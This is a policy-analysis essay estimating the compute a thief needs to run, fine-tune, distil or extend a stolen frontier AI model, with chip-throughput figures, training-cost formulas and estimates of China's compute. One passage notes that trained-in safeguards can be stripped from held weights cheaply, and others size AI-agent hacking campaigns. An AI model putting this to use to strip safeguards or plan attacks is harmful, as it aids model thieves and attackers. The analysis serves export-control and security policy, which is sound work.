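Nevo thought running a stolen model would take negligible compute, while Ord thought it could take more than training. They had different uses in mind. One person with a short list of questions needs a single server, but a company with millions of customers needs thousands of chips. Two formulas give rough figures for these uses and those in between. The first gives how much memory a copy of the model occupies, and therefore the fewest chips that can run it. The second gives how many users or AI agents a given number of chips can serve at once.

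Both depend on the model's size. The developers of leading closed models don't publish this, so estimates have to use open-weight models instead. Mistral Large 4, released in November, has 1.05 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to Mistral (2026).

### The floor for one copy

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips need enough fast memory for the weights and for the text in progress:

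memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1.05 terabytes. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the weights just fit, with 78 gigabytes to spare.

The spare memory has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model reads or writes so that the chips don't have to compute them again for the next one. The cache grows with the number and length of conversations, and the space per token varies a lot between model designs. If each token takes 100 kilobytes, a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes half a gigabyte, and the server has room for about 150 of them. A conversation of a million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, would take 100 gigabytes and wouldn't fit.

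Storing parameters less precisely saves memory, and many models still work well at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. Mistral says the eight-bit version of its previous model, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, runs on one server of H200s or newer B200s, while the four-bit version runs on one server of H100s or A100s. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, two years before the first controls. A four-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would take about 525 gigabytes plus some overhead, compared with the 640 gigabytes in a server of eight H100s.

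The savings come with some loss of quality. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running that model, reports that the four-bit version performs about as well as the eight-bit one with up to 64,000 tokens of text, but its performance drops beyond that. The drop would matter more for a long hacking attempt or a large programming job than for a chemistry question. Older chips also gain no speed from the four-bit format.

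A closed frontier model could be several times larger than Mistral's. If it had ten trillion parameters, an eight-bit copy would need nine H200 servers (72 chips) and a four-bit copy would need five (40 chips). Either setup would leave little memory for long conversations. The minimum number of chips is therefore probably between eight and about a hundred. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, gives a retail rent of $2.05 per chip-hour. At that rate, eight H200s cost about $390 a day.

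The minimum number of chips needed to run a stolen model falls only slowly as chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They found that memory size and speed doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while speed at the most relevant kinds of arithmetic doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years. A given model should therefore fit on half as many new chips after a little over three years. A thief who steals the latest model each time might not need fewer chips, because models may grow as fast as chip memory.

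### Why a busy server gets more from each chip

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read weights from memory before they can use them. With only one user, this reading takes most of the time, so speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second. An H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so eight read about 38. If every token required reading all 1.05 terabytes of Mistral Large 4's weights, a single user could get at most 37 tokens a second.

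Mistral Large 4 avoids most of that reading because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network is split into many small parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token uses 52 billion parameters, about 5% of the total, which raises the theoretical limit for a single user to roughly 740 tokens a second. Real systems fall well short of that limit because the chips also have to exchange results. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model, since the next token may go to any of the other experts.

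Operators get more out of the same hardware by batching, which means processing tokens from many conversations together. The chips read a set of weights once and apply it to every conversation that uses it. Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for one token, but that tokens from different users use different experts. In a large batch, the chips therefore read nearly the whole model.

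DeepSeek's model picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token, so an average expert handles one token in 32. For each expert to process 60 tokens every time its weights are read, the operator needs about 1,900 conversations running at once. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial translation of the company's own account, DeepSeek spread the work across groups of 32 chips to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers.

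A thief with one server and one user therefore leaves most of his chips' capacity unused. This hardly matters if he wants a few answers, but it matters much more if he wants thousands of agents, because his first few dozen chips will produce less output per chip than a large operator's.

Memory also matters when a government decides which chips to restrict. IFP, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that the export rules did not account for this. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which was about 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. IFP wanted BIS either to set a limit on memory bandwidth or to restrict every data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a controlled grade.

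SemiAnalysis' tests give some idea of how much memory matters. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. When each user received 50 tokens a second from DeepSeek's R1 model, an H200 handled 982 tokens a second. An H100 handled only 74, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. The two tests used somewhat different serving software, so memory may not explain the whole thirteenfold gap. At each chip's highest measured rate, where users wait longer, the gap was only about twofold. A thief who can tolerate slow answers loses much less by using the older chip.

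Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes in American policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The gap for inference was probably smaller than 23.6-fold, because chip generations differ less in memory than in arithmetic speed.

### What DeepSeek handled in a day

The number of agents a set of chips can support is

agents at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

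An agent here is any copy of the model that is currently generating text, whether it is answering a customer or working through a task by itself. The formula counts only the tokens the model generates, so the rate per chip has to allow for the time the chips spend processing prompts.

DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for serving V3 and R1 through its website, app and API over 24 hours in February 2025. The figures are old, but they come from a working service rather than a test. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 1,814 chips. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, and a typical user received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

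These figures work out to 1.94 million output tokens a second, or about 1,070 per chip. At 21 tokens a second for each answer, DeepSeek was generating around 93,000 answers at once, or 51 per chip. If the average user used 10,000 tokens that day, the service could have served nearly 17 million people. DeepSeek used 2,224 chips at peak hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. It estimated the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

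DeepSeek also reported 14,800 output tokens a second for servers that only generate output. The translation attributes that rate to a single H800, but Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* correctly attributes it to a server of eight. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a Huawei paper, converts it to 1,850 per chip. The fleet-wide figure of 1,070 per chip is better for estimating how many chips a thief needs, because some chips must also process the prompts.

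DeepSeek's engineers are very good at this, and a thief might not match them, but other people came close within about two months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s running the free serving program SGLang. Its writing servers each produced 22,300 tokens a second, or about 2,800 per chip, at $0.20 per million written tokens.

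Chinese companies can also serve large models on domestic chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that each Huawei Ascend 910C chip generated 2,400 tokens a second when running DeepSeek's model. Each user received 20 tokens a second, so each chip was generating 120 answers at once. Huawei was testing its own product, and the rate covers only generating output. IFP had expected the 910C to reach about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Even at that lower level, the chip would be good enough to run a stolen model of similar size.

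### Larger models on newer chips

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. It is a better stand-in than V3 for a recent frontier model, although closed models may be larger still. SemiAnalysis uses a standard test in which every user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer. Its token rates include both prompts and answers, so only about one token in nine is part of an answer.

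In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, each B200 chip handled 2,178 tokens a second when each user received 30 a second. The model wrote about 240 of those tokens, enough for eight users per chip. When each user received 200 tokens a second, each chip handled only 208, of which the model wrote about 23, so one user needed nearly nine chips. A thief who wants his agents to work quickly therefore needs many more chips to run the same number of agents.

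The H200 did worse. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* gives 344 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 19 tokens a second. If that test also used the 8,000-token prompts, each chip could serve about two users.

These chips served far fewer users than DeepSeek's H800s did in 2025, partly because V4 Pro is a larger model and partly because the workload differs. On the day that DeepSeek described, the H800s reused stored results for more than half of the prompt text, so they read fewer than two new tokens for every token they wrote, while the standard test requires eight. DeepSeek had also tuned a very large system for its own model. The figure for a thief could fall anywhere in this range, and it might start below it.

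Software accounts for much of the difference. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4 Pro for six weeks after its release. On B200s, software improvements alone raised output from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. On AMD's MI355X, the model at first produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, too slow for ordinary use. AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than 100-fold in about a month.

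One of Nvidia's own programs had a worse problem. It ran V4 Pro without crashing but could produce invalid text. SemiAnalysis found the fault and wrote the fix. These were experienced teams working on a public model with a published design, and many people could report mistakes. A thief with an unfamiliar closed model would have to do this work in secret. If his first version ran at a tenth of its potential speed, he would need ten times as many chips until his engineers improved it. But the work takes skill and time rather than chips, so export controls do little to prolong it.

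### From one attack to a fleet of agents

The simulated network attack that Woodward and Rogoyski describe cost about £65 per attempt, which gives a sense of what one serious task might require. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, £65 buys about 17 million tokens. But an agent that takes many small steps mostly rereads its own history, and companies charge much less for text their chips have already processed. Mistral charges $0.70 per million new input tokens, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. If 90% of the tokens were cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, £65 would buy almost 600 million tokens. A reasonable guess between the two is 100 million.

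Eight H200s, each handling 344 tokens a second, would take about ten hours to get through 100 million tokens. That estimate is probably too high, since the standard test doesn't allow for much reuse of earlier results. SemiAnalysis has a second test that replays real coding sessions, in which it says the chips take most of each request from the cache. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports that on this test each B300, a newer chip than the B200, handled 71,955 tokens a second with users receiving 50 a second. At that rate, the whole attempt would use 23 minutes of one chip's time.

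The attempt would still last more than five hours, because that is how long a single agent takes to write a million tokens at 50 a second. The 23 minutes is the agent's share of time on a chip that also serves other agents. A thousand attempts would take about 390 chip-hours on B300s, or two days on one eight-chip server. At the slower H200 rate, an eight-chip server would need about 14 months, and 400 H200s would need a little over a week. The choice of model, the chips and the amount of reused text all matter a good deal to a large campaign, but none of them would prevent the first attempt.

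The table applies the agent formula to larger uses. The first column of chip counts is based on DeepSeek's 2025 rate of 51 answers per chip, and the other two are based on V4 Pro's rates in the standard test.

| Use | DeepSeek's service in 2025 | V4 Pro on B200s | V4 Pro on H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign with 1,200 agents at once | 24 chips | 150 chips | 600 chips |
| Research laboratory with 30,000 agents at once | 590 chips | 3,750 chips | 15,000 chips |
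| Public service writing 93,000 answers at once | 1,800 chips | 11,600 chips | 46,500 chips |

Some of these estimates could be several times too high or too low. Twenty-four chips is almost certainly too few for the hacking campaign, since DeepSeek reached its rate by grouping far more chips together. Agents also keep longer histories than most chats do, which takes more memory. But they spend part of their time waiting for programs to run or websites to load, and other agents can use the chips in the meantime.

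A thief with eight B200s could run about 64 agents at once. A campaign planned for 1,200 agents would take almost 19 times as long, which gives defenders a chance to notice the early attacks and fix the flaws they exploited.

A laboratory that wanted 30,000 agents could run fewer and wait longer for results. With 1,000 B200s, it could run 8,000, which is still a useful number of AI researchers. Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the victim's own research moves.

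A chip shortage could prevent a thief from running a public service. Customers won't wait a day for an answer, so an operator who lacks the chips has to turn them away or give them a weaker model. A large service is also harder to hide because it uses more electricity. Shan and colleagues estimate that a B200 draws 2.17 kilowatts, including the data centre's overhead. At that rate, one server would draw about 17 kilowatts, and 11,600 chips would draw 25 megawatts.

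### How longer reasoning and cheaper tokens change the numbers

The agent formula doesn't include the length of a task. Another formula puts numbers on Ord's point that the same chips finish fewer tasks when each one needs longer reasoning:

tasks per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 ÷ tokens per task

Eight B200s running V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second per user would write about 167 million tokens a day. That is enough for 167,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, but only 167 answers of a million tokens. The group in the example for Nevo's argument, which has 10,000 questions that each take a million tokens, would need about two months on that server, or a little over a year on eight H200s. These are probably overestimates, because much of the computing in the standard test goes to reading long prompts, while a model that reasons at length mostly writes.

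The delay is modest for a group that is willing to wait, or that has ten servers instead of one. But if hard problems came to need 100 million tokens each, the eight B200s would finish fewer than two a day, and a shortage of chips would begin to protect against even fairly small projects. Ord's argument could then apply to the users Nevo was worried about, though only on tasks where the extra reasoning improves the answer.

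Falling costs have the opposite effect, but better chips help a thief only if he can obtain them. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives a rate of 1,779 tokens a second per B300 chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, nearly twice the H200's rate. The cost was almost the same on both chips, at 34 or 35 cents per million tokens, because the B300 costs more to rent. An ordinary customer might therefore not care which one he used, but a thief who could get only 100 chips would get nearly twice the output from B300s.

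The gains are larger when manufacturers connect many chips closely. Nvidia claims that its GB200 system, which links 72 chips, runs Mistral Large 3 up to ten times faster than H200s do, though that is a best case. Shan and colleagues also found that the similar GB300 system ran V4 Pro at $0.156 per million written tokens, well ahead of everything else they tested. Its 72 chips can share a mixture-of-experts model over fast links, while eight-chip servers have to communicate with each other over a slower network. A control that keeps such systems from a thief therefore limits his computing capacity more than a count of his chips would suggest.

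Some savings come from the model's design. Nvidia says DeepSeek V4 needs 73% less arithmetic per token than DeepSeek V3.2 and 90% less memory for the key-value cache, according to 4o4 AI's *Build with DeepSeek V4 Using NVIDIA Blackwell and GPU-Accelerated Endpoints*. A thief can't make a change like that to a finished model without retraining it, but if the victim has already made it, the thief gets the savings with the weights. A newer stolen model may therefore need fewer chips to run than an older one.

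## How much compute it takes to adapt a stolen model or build on it

A thief who only wants to run a stolen model can start with one or a few servers. The cost of changing the model or training a better one varies far more. A little fine-tuning can cost less than $100 in chip time, while the research behind a new frontier model costs billions of dollars a year.

### From fine-tuning to further pre-training

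A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process it and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) take the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's, as 989 trillion operations a second and assume that training on text uses 15% to 35% of it. At 25%, one H100 does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. They price that hour at $1.50 to $3, so $2 is a reasonable working figure.

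A thief could fine-tune a model like Mistral Large 4, which uses 52 billion parameters per token, on 10,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each in about 35 chip-hours, at a cost of $70. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the stolen model on that many tokens would take about 2,200 chip-hours and cost $4,500. An inexperienced team might need several times as long. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) also describes fine-tuning as relatively cheap and within reach of small teams or even individuals.

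Memory is a bigger obstacle than chip time. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need about 17 terabytes of memory, or at least 120 H200s. Some methods train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which takes only a few servers. Whoever holds the weights can also remove trained-in safeguards with little compute, a weakness of open-weight models that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

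Large-scale reinforcement learning takes much more compute. The model attempts many hard problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing in AI, assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models needed 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. For a model on the scale of GPT-4o, that is 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, the training would take 280,000 to 42 million chip-hours and cost $560,000 to $84 million. These estimates rest on rough assumptions about models from 2024, and laboratories probably use more compute for this stage now.

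Continued pre-training means training the model further on a large amount of new text. Training the Mistral-sized model on another ten trillion tokens would take a thief about 3.5 million chip-hours, at a cost of $7 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o used between 1% and 100% of the original training compute, or 110,000 to 56 million chip-hours. The range is so wide because an update can add one skill or nearly repeat the whole training run.

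The table gives the time each step would take on 1,000 H100s, including distillation and a year of research. The next two parts explain how much compute those two steps need.

| Step | H100 chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 35 to 2,200 | 2 minutes to 2 hours |
| Distillation into a smaller model | 2,100 to 130,000 | 2 hours to 5 days |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 280,000 to 42 million | 12 days to 5 years |
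| Continued pre-training | 110,000 to 56 million | 5 days to 6 years |
| A year of research at MiniMax or Z.ai | 70 million to 110 million | 8 to 12 years |
| A year of research at OpenAI in 2024 | 2.5 billion | 285 years |

No plausible chip control would stop a thief from fine-tuning the model. A thief with 1,000 chips could also do a modest amount of reinforcement learning or further pre-training, but not the research needed to develop a new frontier model.

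### Distilling a model the thief already holds

Distillation takes compute both to produce training material with a stronger model and to train a weaker model on it. CNAS, an American think tank, lists four ways to use the stronger model: writing new training data, producing worked reasoning, cleaning existing data, and grading the weaker model's answers.

A thief who distils a stolen model into a smaller one has to supply the computing for both models, while a company that distils through the developer's service supplies it only for the smaller one. However, the thief gets better training data. American developers often hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that competitors can't train on it, but a thief with the weights can read all of it. He can also record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches the smaller model more than the chosen token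 alone would.

At the rate DeepSeek achieved in 2025, about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, generating a dataset the size of R1's would take about 1,700 chip-hours. Training a smaller model that uses ten billion parameters per token on that dataset would take another 430. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together extracted far more, 150 to 400 billion tokens, from Anthropic's Claude. Generating 400 billion tokens and training the same small model on them would take about 130,000 chip-hours. A larger stolen model or worse software could make these figures several times higher.

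Running the smaller model could soon save more compute than distillation used. Suppose the smaller model needs a fifth as much compute to run as the stolen one, and the thief has 1,000 chips. The larger project would occupy all of them for about five and a half days. After that, the same chips could do five times as much work each day, so he would make up the lost output in a day and a half. A chip shortage therefore limits serving less after distillation, at least for work the smaller model does well enough.

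It is hard to say how much of a stolen model's work a smaller model trained on its outputs could do. CNAS reports that limited tests of publicly available distilled models found real improvements on specific benchmarks. To measure the effect on a leading model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The smaller model would probably do worst on long, unfamiliar problems, so a thief would have reason to keep running the original for those.

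### Why the experiments cost most

Before a laboratory starts a large training run, it tries out ideas on smaller ones. It generates data, tests different mixtures of text, and trains models it never releases. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

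The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. It estimated the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The total is approximate because the investor documents included projections for the end of the year. But the final runs would be a small share even if the total were off by a billion dollars or two.

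Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% if that model is excluded. All of these figures measure spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, but a thief would still need the chips while they sat idle.

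More recent figures cover only total spending. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. It thinks GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The share for experiments isn't public.

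Stolen weights contain the results of the experiments that worked, but the thief can't learn from them which ideas failed or which ones the developer plans to try next. He needs to know both to build a better model. At $2 per chip-hour, the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai would rent about 8,000 and 12,000 H100s for a year, respectively. That is a rough minimum for a laboratory that wants to build its own successor to the stolen model while staying some way behind the frontier. A chip shortage would hinder a thief far more in building a successor than in fine-tuning or distillation.

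### What stolen research secrets add

A thief who also knew how the developer built the model could skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can repeat the result for much less. OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest about a tenth of the original cost. The competitor would have to spend at least that much, because they would still need to adapt the recipe to their own chips and data.

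Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive on whether followers already spend a smaller share on experiments than leaders do. Followers might, because they can learn from published papers and from the leaders' models. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. If learning all the victim's secrets gave a thief a year of progress, he could do with 10,000 chips the training that would otherwise have taken him nearly 30,000. To make up for the sixteenfold gap in compute that 80,000 Hours estimated between the United States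 and China, he would need about two and a half years' worth of secrets, and the victim would still have the same secrets and more chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that insights are in some respects more valuable than the weights of any one model, because a laboratory can use them in each new model it trains. They call this a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much better at following instructions. Anyone who learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though the method alone wouldn't have given them a working model. A thief who steals weights may also learn some of the techniques behind them.

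Stolen insights depend more on compute than stolen weights do. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. How much it helps may also depend on the size of the training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, but only 1.5-fold on a small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a simple model:

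capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. If real training is even partly like this, chip controls also reduce the value of stolen research, because a thief with few chips couldn't fully use many of the techniques he learned.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

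A stolen model keeps its abilities while the victim's newer models improve. The lead it gives a laboratory lasts until the laboratory would have had an equally good model of its own. That period is roughly as long as the laboratory's lag behind the victim.

CAISI measures this lag with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

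p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI measures how far a model lags by estimating its ability from many test results and finding an earlier American model with about the same ability. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which put the lag at about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched models only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found a lag of about six months overall but only four in hacking.

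In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It said the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation.

Benchmark scores can understate the American lead over China, because a small difference in scores can represent many months of progress when a test has become too easy for the best models. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only 3% on benchmark scores, a record low. On LiveBench, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, says that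 evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind and steals the best American model on the day of its release, January 1. It needs a month to get the model running well, so it can use the model from February 1. It would have matched that model by itself on August 1, so the theft gains it six months. By May 1, the stolen model is four months behind the victim's latest. If a chip shortage delayed wide use of the stolen model until then, the laboratory would lose three of the six months.

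A model can fall in the rankings even faster. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model performance in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3 was as capable in September as in July, but other companies had released models that ranked above it.

A thief who doesn't train models would compare the stolen model with those he could download. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A criminal with only a home computer could therefore get a comparable model free within about a year, and sooner if he could afford a server for a larger open-weight model. As Nevo argued, getting a free model later matters little to a thief who plans a single catastrophic use, since he could carry it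 out with the stolen one long before then.

### When the gain could compound

The example of the Chinese laboratory assumes that the stolen model doesn't change the pace of the laboratory's research. That is doubtful in 2026, because developers already use their models to write code and run experiments.

A modest speed-up in research would add only a little to the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In their framework, if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input that makes up a third of spending raises research output by about a third of 1%. If the stolen model doubled the laboratory's effective workforce while its chips stayed the same, research would speed up by a factor of about 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The laboratory would match the stolen model by itself after 5.6 months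 rather than seven. It would then be 5.6 months behind the victim, and it would keep this 1.4-month gain even though the stolen model was no longer better than its own.

The gain would be much larger if each improvement in AI made the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop could accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × extra research per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

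The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, which means that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive.

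Cunningham and colleagues estimated the middle term by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true product was probably lower. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

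That conclusion is based on an average over more than a year, and the return on the latest models could be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note that July (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. If such an acceleration began, a laboratory that stole a model at the right moment could gain far more than the six months in the example.

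A laboratory may not have enough chips to run AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model. It may also run short of data, or of people to do the parts of research that AI does badly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing software faster, but these gains can run out quickly. A program that already uses a chip at half its potential speed can at most be made twice as fast. Even that would be useful to a thief, because the stolen model could help write the software that serves it and so get more out of his chips.

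Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better models bring in revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips help produce better models. Export controls could weaken this loop for a thief because he couldn't buy the best chips, however much the stolen model earned him. The American laboratory he stole from could still buy them, so its research loop would be faster than any the theft started in China, much as in the AI 2027 scenario.

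The most important unknown for chip controls is how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If they are good at choosing which experiments to run, a laboratory with few chips could still speed up a great deal. But if each new idea needs its own large test, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. One attempt to measure this from changes in prices and spending was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A simpler first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

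## How much compute thieves already have and how fast controls could change it

A thief starts with the chips he already has. A criminal group may have none. China, the potential thief that officials and researchers discuss most, has the equivalent of millions of H100s, though outsiders can only estimate the number.

### What China has

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026), the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled in or rented abroad. He estimated the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This unit compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The table gives his central estimates.

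| Origin | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s, bought before the October 2022 rule | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800s and H800s, bought before the October 2023 rule | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20s, bought before April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascends | 1.25 million | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 1.2 million | 204,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 378,000 | 452,000 |
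| Chips rented abroad | no count | 1,026,000 |

About 1.8 million of these H100e are in China itself. Zakaria is most confident in his figures for legal purchases, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, and least confident in his figure for rented chips.

Estimates of China's share of world compute differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e estimated in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) raises the share to around 9%, and adding Zakaria's estimate of rented chips raises it to about 14%. In spring 2025, Heim's RAND commentary put China's share at 12% and the United States' at 77%.

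China's stock of AI compute is growing, but its share of the world total has been falling because the world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that year, nearly as much compute as all the chips in mainland China.

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much work Chinese chips do. In the second part of ChinaTalk's study, he estimates that the country's inference would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Deployed chips are idle part of the time, so he allows 431,000 for inference and adds 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million.

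The match with Zakaria's figure is weaker support than it looks. Corvino assumed that 20% of the chips were working, largely based on conversations with people in the field. His method would give 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Epoch AI's figures aren't an independent check either, since Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for many of the legal sales.

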